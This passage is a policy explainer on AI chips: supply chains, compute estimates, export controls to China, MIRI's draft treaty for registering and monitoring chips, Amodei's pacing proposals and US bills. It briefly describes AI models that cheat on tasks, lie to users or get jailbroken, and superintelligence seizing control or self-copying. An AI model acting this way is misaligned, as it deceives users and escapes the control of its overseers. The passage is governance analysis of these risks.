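# Limits on AI chips, surveillance of computing and police enforcement

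## AI chips and the three ways to restrict them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations at the core of modern artificial intelligence. Companies use these chips to create and run AI systems, and the most ambitious projects need tens or hundreds of thousands at a time. Because only a handful of firms make them, governments that want to slow, steer or watch AI have looked to its hardware. The United States already restricts which chips companies may sell to China. Some researchers want much stricter limits, up to an international halt on large-scale AI development, while others think the state should leave computing alone.

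*AI Chips*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the focus on hardware is practical because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls. Files can cross a border in seconds, while chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity, and officials can count them.

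### What an AI chip does

An ordinary computer's central processor carries out varied instructions, a few at a time. AI requires enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time, so an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does similar sums for every point on a screen. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, manufacturers still design many gaming cards around graphics but now build some GPUs mainly for AI. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) was designed specifically for AI rather than graphics. The boundary between gaming and AI chips is not sharp, since a gaming card can run a small AI model. However, gaming cards generally lack high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind of memory that sits right beside the processor,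 and the fast links that let thousands of chips work as one machine.

Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. They give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a job in total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 at its full rated speed would take 64 years to do that much work, so developers join chips into clusters that can work on one task. A cluster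 of 2,000 H100s running at half the rated speed would need a little over three weeks.

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

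Training means creating or changing a model, while inference means running a finished one, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This overlap complicates any rule against large training runs, because an official who finds a cluster does not yet know whether its owner is using it for training.

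### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, began as a set of design files. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and few companies attempt it. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing capacity sold by the five main designers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and the Chinese firm Huawei 3%. Google seems to have kept pace with the market since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put third-quarter 2026 shipments by Broadcom, Google's partner in producing the TPU, at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about twice Google's figure for late 2025, and the market doubles every nine months.

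Nvidia sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chip by forming circuits in layers on discs of silicon, called wafers, through hundreds of steps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components gives a central estimate that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity in the generations of technology that leading AI chips use, known as 5-nanometre and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to pattern the finest features, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

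The high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It is the most expensive part of the chip, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, even though the market for it had roughly doubled in a year, to $35 billion. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS. Industry estimates put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly five times what it was two years before. The finished chip is sold about ten weeks after the silicon is made.

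After packaging, a wider set of companies handles the chips. Assemblers fit them to boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a chip designer's immediate customer can be one of these assemblers rather than the company that will use the chips, so a record of the first sale may not show where a chip ends up.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use from such firms. Chips are harder to trace to buildings than to owners. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* cover an estimated 44% of global capacity. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

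Huawei is the main exception to this chain. After US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, it arranged separate manufacturing for its Ascend chips, which were about 6% of 2025's AI chips by number.

### How much AI computing exists

By the end of 2025 the main designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 20 million physical chips had shipped by then. The two figures match by coincidence, since older and weaker chips count for less than one H100 and newer ones for more. Only about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The estimates are also rough because most of the ranges for individual chips span a factor of two, and Epoch AI neither subtracts retired chips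 nor counts the smaller designers.

Total capacity tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the capacity designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for inference by AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need a lot of memory, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A legal limit in H100-equivalents would not capture all of that growth, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed.

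If world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a rule that applied only to new chips would cover about 62% of it after one year and about 85% after two. The rule would never cover chips sold before it began, and each year of delay would add to their number.

### Production limits, monitoring and enforcement

Limits on making and selling chips, such as production caps and export licences, determine how many are made and who may have them. Monitoring powers let officials learn where chips are and what their owners do with them, through compulsory registration, reports on use, inspections, or identity checks on customers who rent computing. The state enforces these rules through investigations, searches, seizure of equipment, fines and prosecutions.

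Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so a firm would pay a little over $6 million for a cluster of 200. If the chips ran at half their rated speed, the cluster could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in just under eight months.

A limit on sales burdens the firm before the chips are delivered. The firm must tell the seller who it is and what it wants the chips for, and it may have to wait for a licence. If production is capped, it may pay more or find no chips to buy. The state needs a licensing office and must closely monitor a few manufacturers. After delivery, a rule that covers only sales requires nothing more of the firm unless it wants to pass the chips on.

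Monitoring rules would let the firm buy chips freely but require it to declare them, report their location, keep records and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues, whose institute advocates a halt, would go further and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, so the firm would have to move its cluster into one. The state would need a register, inspectors who understand the equipment, and a law that gives them the right to enter.

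Enforcement places no extra burden on the firm as long as it complies. If the firm conceals the cluster or resells the chips to a forbidden buyer, it risks a search, the loss of $6 million of equipment and a trial. The state then has to find the chips, show who controlled them and persuade a court.

A government can partly make up for weakness in one of these areas with strength in another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains how this would work under an international agreement. If new chips can go only to monitored facilities, the authorities need to search for hidden chips just once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones can reach hidden sites after that. If anyone can buy chips, the authorities have to keep searching. The five main designers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, enough for more than 22,000 clusters the size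 of the one in the example.

Weak monitoring leaves more work to investigators and police, as the US controls on chip sales to China illustrate. The controls restrict sales, but officials have had limited means of tracking chips afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone can see of the smuggling. Investigators have to infer it from indirect evidence such as trade statistics. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs identity checks on cloud companies' customers just to enforce its existing policies.

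This substitution has limits. A production cap does not affect chips already in use, and a register without penalties lists only the owners who choose to register. A cap also raises the price for every buyer, including the great majority who intend no harm, whereas enforcement, at least in principle, affects only those under suspicion. Much of the disagreement over AI hardware is about which of these burdens to accept.

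The law on sales is the most developed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. The United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment and key components such as high-bandwidth memory. Bills before the US Congress would change who may buy AI chips. Caps on AI chip production are still only a proposal.

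There is much less law on monitoring. Several governments impose duties on developers of models whose training exceeds a set amount of computing, but these duties don't extend to the owners of the chips. General registration of clusters, compulsory consolidation in monitored data centres and routine inspection of chip owners are still proposals. These proposals are popular among people who design international agreements. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would cap production.

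Enforcement requires an existing rule. Violating US export controls is a crime, so prosecutors can pursue a smuggler now. They could not charge the firm in the example for failing to register its 200 chips until a legislature had made registration compulsory.

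## The case for halting AI training by registering and gathering chips

The strictest proposals for AI hardware come from people who think companies should stop building more capable AI altogether, for decades if necessary. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, turned that view into a draft international agreement of fifteen articles. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their reasoning runs as follows:

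- ASI could kill everyone.
- Nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
- Of the things a developer needs to build it, chips are the easiest for governments to control.
- Governments should therefore count the chips, gather them in known places and watch how their owners use them.

### The danger from superintelligence

Scher and colleagues think that an AI much more capable than people, with goals that people did not choose, could permanently take control from humanity. It might then kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of a project that took no account of human survival. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of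 a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

These numbers are guesses, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Most of the researchers surveyed gave a figure below 10%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed probability. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices can make it very small.

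Scher and colleagues reply that the case for a halt does not need certainty. Nuclear regulators require costly precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, so by that standard a 10% chance of extinction is clearly too high. The comparison works for anyone whose estimate is near 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand has more reason to weigh it against the downsides of a halt, and a survey cannot show which estimate is right.

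### Whether anyone can make it safe

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues see signs that developers do not fully control even today's models. Users can get round the safeguards with carefully written prompts, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The researchers expect harder problems in stronger systems, when people might not be able to recover from a mistake.

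Some AI companies hope AI will do much of the work of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If it can, a short pause might be enough. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Scher and colleagues think any AI strong enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. They allow that the plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, and they want a halt that can last decades because nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. Much of this dispute is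 about whether methods that work on today's models will also work on far stronger ones, which experiments on today's models can't fully answer.

### Why chips, and what else the plan needs

Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power and better algorithms. The draft starts with computing power because officials can count chips but not copies of an algorithm.

Better algorithms undermine this plan because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about one-eightieth as much computing in four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If the trend continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and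 Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

Their answer is to restrict research as well. Article VIII of the draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. According to the paper, this is manageable because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. But about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

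The research ban repairs the argument but has a serious drawback. The case for controlling chips was based on the difficulty of controlling software, yet the ban would require governments to police ideas about software too. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Governments therefore have reason to look for chips already in use, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. One per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000. In a single cluster at half their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half.

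Voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. According to the paper, remote monitoring can't be trusted yet either, because controls on the chips themselves will probably need another two to five years of development before they could withstand a determined state. Until then, inspectors have to know where the chips are and be able to reach them.

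Scher and colleagues largely agree with the objection that a country which stops will be overtaken. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between only those two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want an agreement that covers every country, with access to chips as a reward for joining and sanctions for those who refuse.

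### The draft agreement, step by step

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

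Article V gives each state 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The threshold is set at 16 because few individuals own that much hardware and a smaller cluster would take years to reach the banned amount of training. Each state would also hand over a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that links them, and would update it at least every 90 days.

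A firm with 200 H100s in its own building would probably have to send them to a larger data centre and use them over a network, though it would still own them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, provided they admitted inspectors. Before anyone moved chips, even within a country, the state would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

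Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could locate large data centres within days or weeks, because they are visible and draw a lot of power. They also admit that moving the smaller clusters could take longer than finding them, because the coalition might first have to build facilities to hold them. By their account, 120 days looks realistic for declaring the large sites but doubtful for gathering everything else.

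**Tracking new chips.** Under Article VI, monitoring would begin at the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and would follow each chip through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to its installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could also limit total production. Sales between member states would normally be allowed, and sales to other countries refused. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter than those for chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a state that built its own factories and then left the agreement could keep producing chips long afterwards.

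**Checking how owners use the chips.** Once the chips are in known places, inspectors still have to establish that nobody is using them for forbidden training. Article VII lists several methods that they could combine:

- inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras, to show that nobody has removed or rewired the equipment;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which give clues to the kind of work in progress;
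- declarations by the operator of what the chips have been doing;
- reruns of some of the declared work, to see whether it matches the declaration;
- controls on the chips, including a means of switching them off remotely.

Network traffic can help inspectors distinguish training from inference because training, at least with the algorithms of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips. Inspectors could also require slow cables, which would let an operator run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

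Much of this has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Scher and colleagues caution that such examples show only that governments can accept intrusive inspection, not that it would work on AI.

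Military and intelligence agencies have data centres that they would not want foreigners to enter, so the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This is a weakness because a rival government would most expect to find a secret project at those sites.

The more serious problem is that the draft allows people to keep running existing models, based on a judgement in August 2025 that those models could do little to bring ASI closer. That judgement already looks dated, because by September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Inspectors can tell training from inference more easily than they can tell harmless inference from AI research, and Scher and colleagues expected checks to become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited. An agreement signed now would probably need the more invasive kind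 of monitoring from the start.

Gathering the chips is also meant to make them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. The text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that ASI would cause human extinction, has "destroy" where the paper has "disable". According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would start with measures such as sanctions but, as a last resort, permit narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing ASI.

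Other plans for a halt differ mainly in the limits they set and how they would enforce them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would permit training up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, but would also cap how fast a model may run. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence and licences for less powerful systems. *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the chips themselves, with tamper-proof limits on how much computation they will perform. MIRI's draft could start with existing chips but would need many more inspectors.

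### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could also expose trade or military secrets. The agreement might fail, since a state could run a covert project or withdraw. Because the chips would still exist, that state might build ASI before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the chip factories could lengthen the time a state would need to build ASI to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep both so that people can go on using today's AI.

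They also accept that a government could turn the system against its own people. The system would put AI infrastructure in a limited number of known places, let officials see what developers train, and keep records on researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards.

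This defence depends on the earlier premises. It compares the surveillance with a future in which someone builds ASI and controls it, although the main argument for a halt is that nobody knows how to control it. Readers who expect ASI soon may well accept the surveillance, but those who doubt it is coming will see the state gaining definite new powers to prevent something that might never happen. Multilateral control is also only limited reassurance, because the council would begin with two governments, each with a veto.

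### Keeping the option open

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, has since made a more modest proposal. He argues that governments need not decide now whether to halt AI, but should make sure they still can. He describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are better algorithms and new approaches to AI that need much less computing. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can copy itself and survive without human help.

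The creation of such a model matters so much because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. A company might delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Officials would then have to search for clusters small enough to fit in an office.

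Barnett considers the spread of hardware difficult but not impossible to reverse. He recommends that governments locate existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate later. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage these buyers to rent computing from large data centres. Epoch AI's figures give him some support. At the end of 2025, the five largest owners held 71% of computing capacity, which should make tracking easier, but the remaining 29% was still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

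This argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI will probably kill us. A government that only wants the power to slow AI down, or to insist on certain safety methods, would need much the same records and inspections. But Barnett understates the present costs when he calls them relatively small. The firm with 200 H100s might no longer be able to buy its own chips. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so his advice to act early would be the same in any year, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

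### Slowing down without stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to lose its benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

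His November essay outlines a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An agency could block a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

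None of the five parts limits how many chips an American company may own or requires it to register or move them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter, notes that in September Amodei considered a limit on the computing used for research, but now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. He reasons that such thresholds reward companies for making models safer, while a computing limit only slows them down.

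The head of Anthropic wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they think nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability at the end of training already has the weights, which leads to Barnett's problem of proving that they have been deleted. Amodei's agency could stop a training run partway, but that helps only if the tests catch the ability in time. Computing limits avoid this problem because officials can calculate the size of a run before it begins. But they are cruder because they would stop harmless large models along with dangerous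 ones unless the authorities granted an exception.

It is unclear how far Amodei's objection would apply to a halt that everyone joined. His worry about authoritarian states concerns a pause by the United States alone, and thezvi asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) question even the worry about a US-only pause in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less to steal.

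Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. In September, they introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calculates that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto.

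### What the United States and China have agreed

A worldwide halt would need both the US and Chinese governments, which have so far agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

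Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has announced a shared limit on training or a joint count of chips.

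MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft all at once. It proposes that each of the two countries begin by tracking its own AI hardware. Later, they would open secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most powerful systems and test inspection methods together. The hotline is a small part of that stage.

Wiblin thinks tighter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington ever sought a treaty. But they could also make a treaty harder to reach, judging by the reaction in Beijing to Amodei's September essay, which combined cooperation on safety with continued export controls. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development through technological barriers.

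## The case for restricting who may buy chips

Supporters of export controls in Congress openly want to hold back China's AI, but they would let American companies make, buy and run as many AI chips as they like. According to The Ripon Society (2026), Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks Congress normally should not tell chip companies where to sell. He makes an exception for AI chips because he considers them essential to military power.

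Mast's committee compares the chips to weapons. Its press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons among their military uses. Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, and the committee wants similar powers over chips.

### Why chips, and why China

The argument assumes that computing power largely decides which country leads in AI. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Mast's committee in January that selling the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, to China would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

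Progress in AI depends on more than computing power, though. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could repeat the leader's training runs about two years later. They put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind, so something besides chips must be helping it. In a joint statement, the chairmen of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) and the Foreign Affairs Committee blamed smuggling, remote access to American technology, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chip controls can limit smuggling and remote access but do little about distillation.

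Controls also work only if China cannot make enough of its own chips. According to Asianet Newsable, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says Chinese AI still relies heavily on American technology. Sales figures support his claim. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei sold roughly 135,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia sold nearly 3 million.

Finally, the controls have to last long enough to matter. The two chairmen said in April, after a classified briefing, that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American lead, but outsiders can't check the evidence, and both men already wanted tighter rules. How long the controls need to last depends on when AI becomes decisive. A two-year delay could matter a lot if that happens before 2030, but much less if it takes decades and China has time to build its own industry.

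### The reversals on the H200

The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Until late 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, had a default policy of refusing applications to sell the chip to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were planning further restrictions and believed President Trump agreed with them. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that the policy changed suddenly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Trump and recommended the sales.

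Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of equal or lower performance. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Buyers had to screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China could receive no more than half the number sold in the United States, and that the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue.

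Nvidia's top lawyer told Mast's committee that the company had asked two of the Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for their views on the Commerce Department's proposed conditions and had passed those views on to officials. Khaleej Times could not establish whether the department adopted any of the changes they suggested (*Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with companies applying for licences.

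The bureau approved large sales of AI chips to China, but deliveries were small. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026 and cover chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

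All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, notes that only Tencent was on the list when the bureau approved the sales and that the Pentagon added the others in June. The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

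None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia later told investors that it had delivered a fraction of its authorised H200s, and in November it said it had stopped. In about a year, the government had gone from refusing licences by default to approving large sales. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added roughly 879,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock, more than Huawei would sell in a year and a half at its late-2025 rate. Licensing decisions on that scale could matter more to China's computing than anything Huawei does in the short term.

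### The bills in the defence package

Many in Congress no longer trust the administration to make these decisions alone. Their bills gained support in November, when Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of supplying restricted chips to China. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

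On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that Scott's approval was the last that supporters needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three now have a good chance of becoming law. When Eastland wrote the next day, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. People familiar with the talks told her that the bills had changed little, so earlier drafts are a reasonable guide.

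**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress a say over chip sales and ban sales of the most powerful chips to China. Mast (2026) set out a detailed version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

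The June text would forbid sales of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more to companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or have a parent company there. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed that limit, but the H200 does not. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit drops to 4,800 or lower, depending on the design. That would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the main limit, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

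Older chips not covered by the ban, including the H200, would need individual licences. Officials would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence. They would also have to certify that the buyer does not support the Chinese military and that the sale would not erode the American lead in installed computing. Congress could block a sale by joint resolution, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto if the president wanted the sale.

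Another provision, which may have more immediate effect, would cancel existing licences and make officials refuse all new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy. The June text sets no deadline for that strategy, so the administration could shorten or prolong the freeze by choosing when to submit it.

Eastland says the ban on the most powerful chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The June text has no end date but lets the Commerce Department change the technical limits starting two years after it delivers the strategy.

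The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking, after a sale, whether anyone had diverted advanced AI chips to a forbidden destination. It covers chips that companies send to, or transfer within, any foreign country, including allies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that Mast's committee passed in March, which would let the department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical methods. The options include remote location checks and on-site audits, so the law would not necessarily put a tracking device in every chip.

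The deadlines in that version are long:

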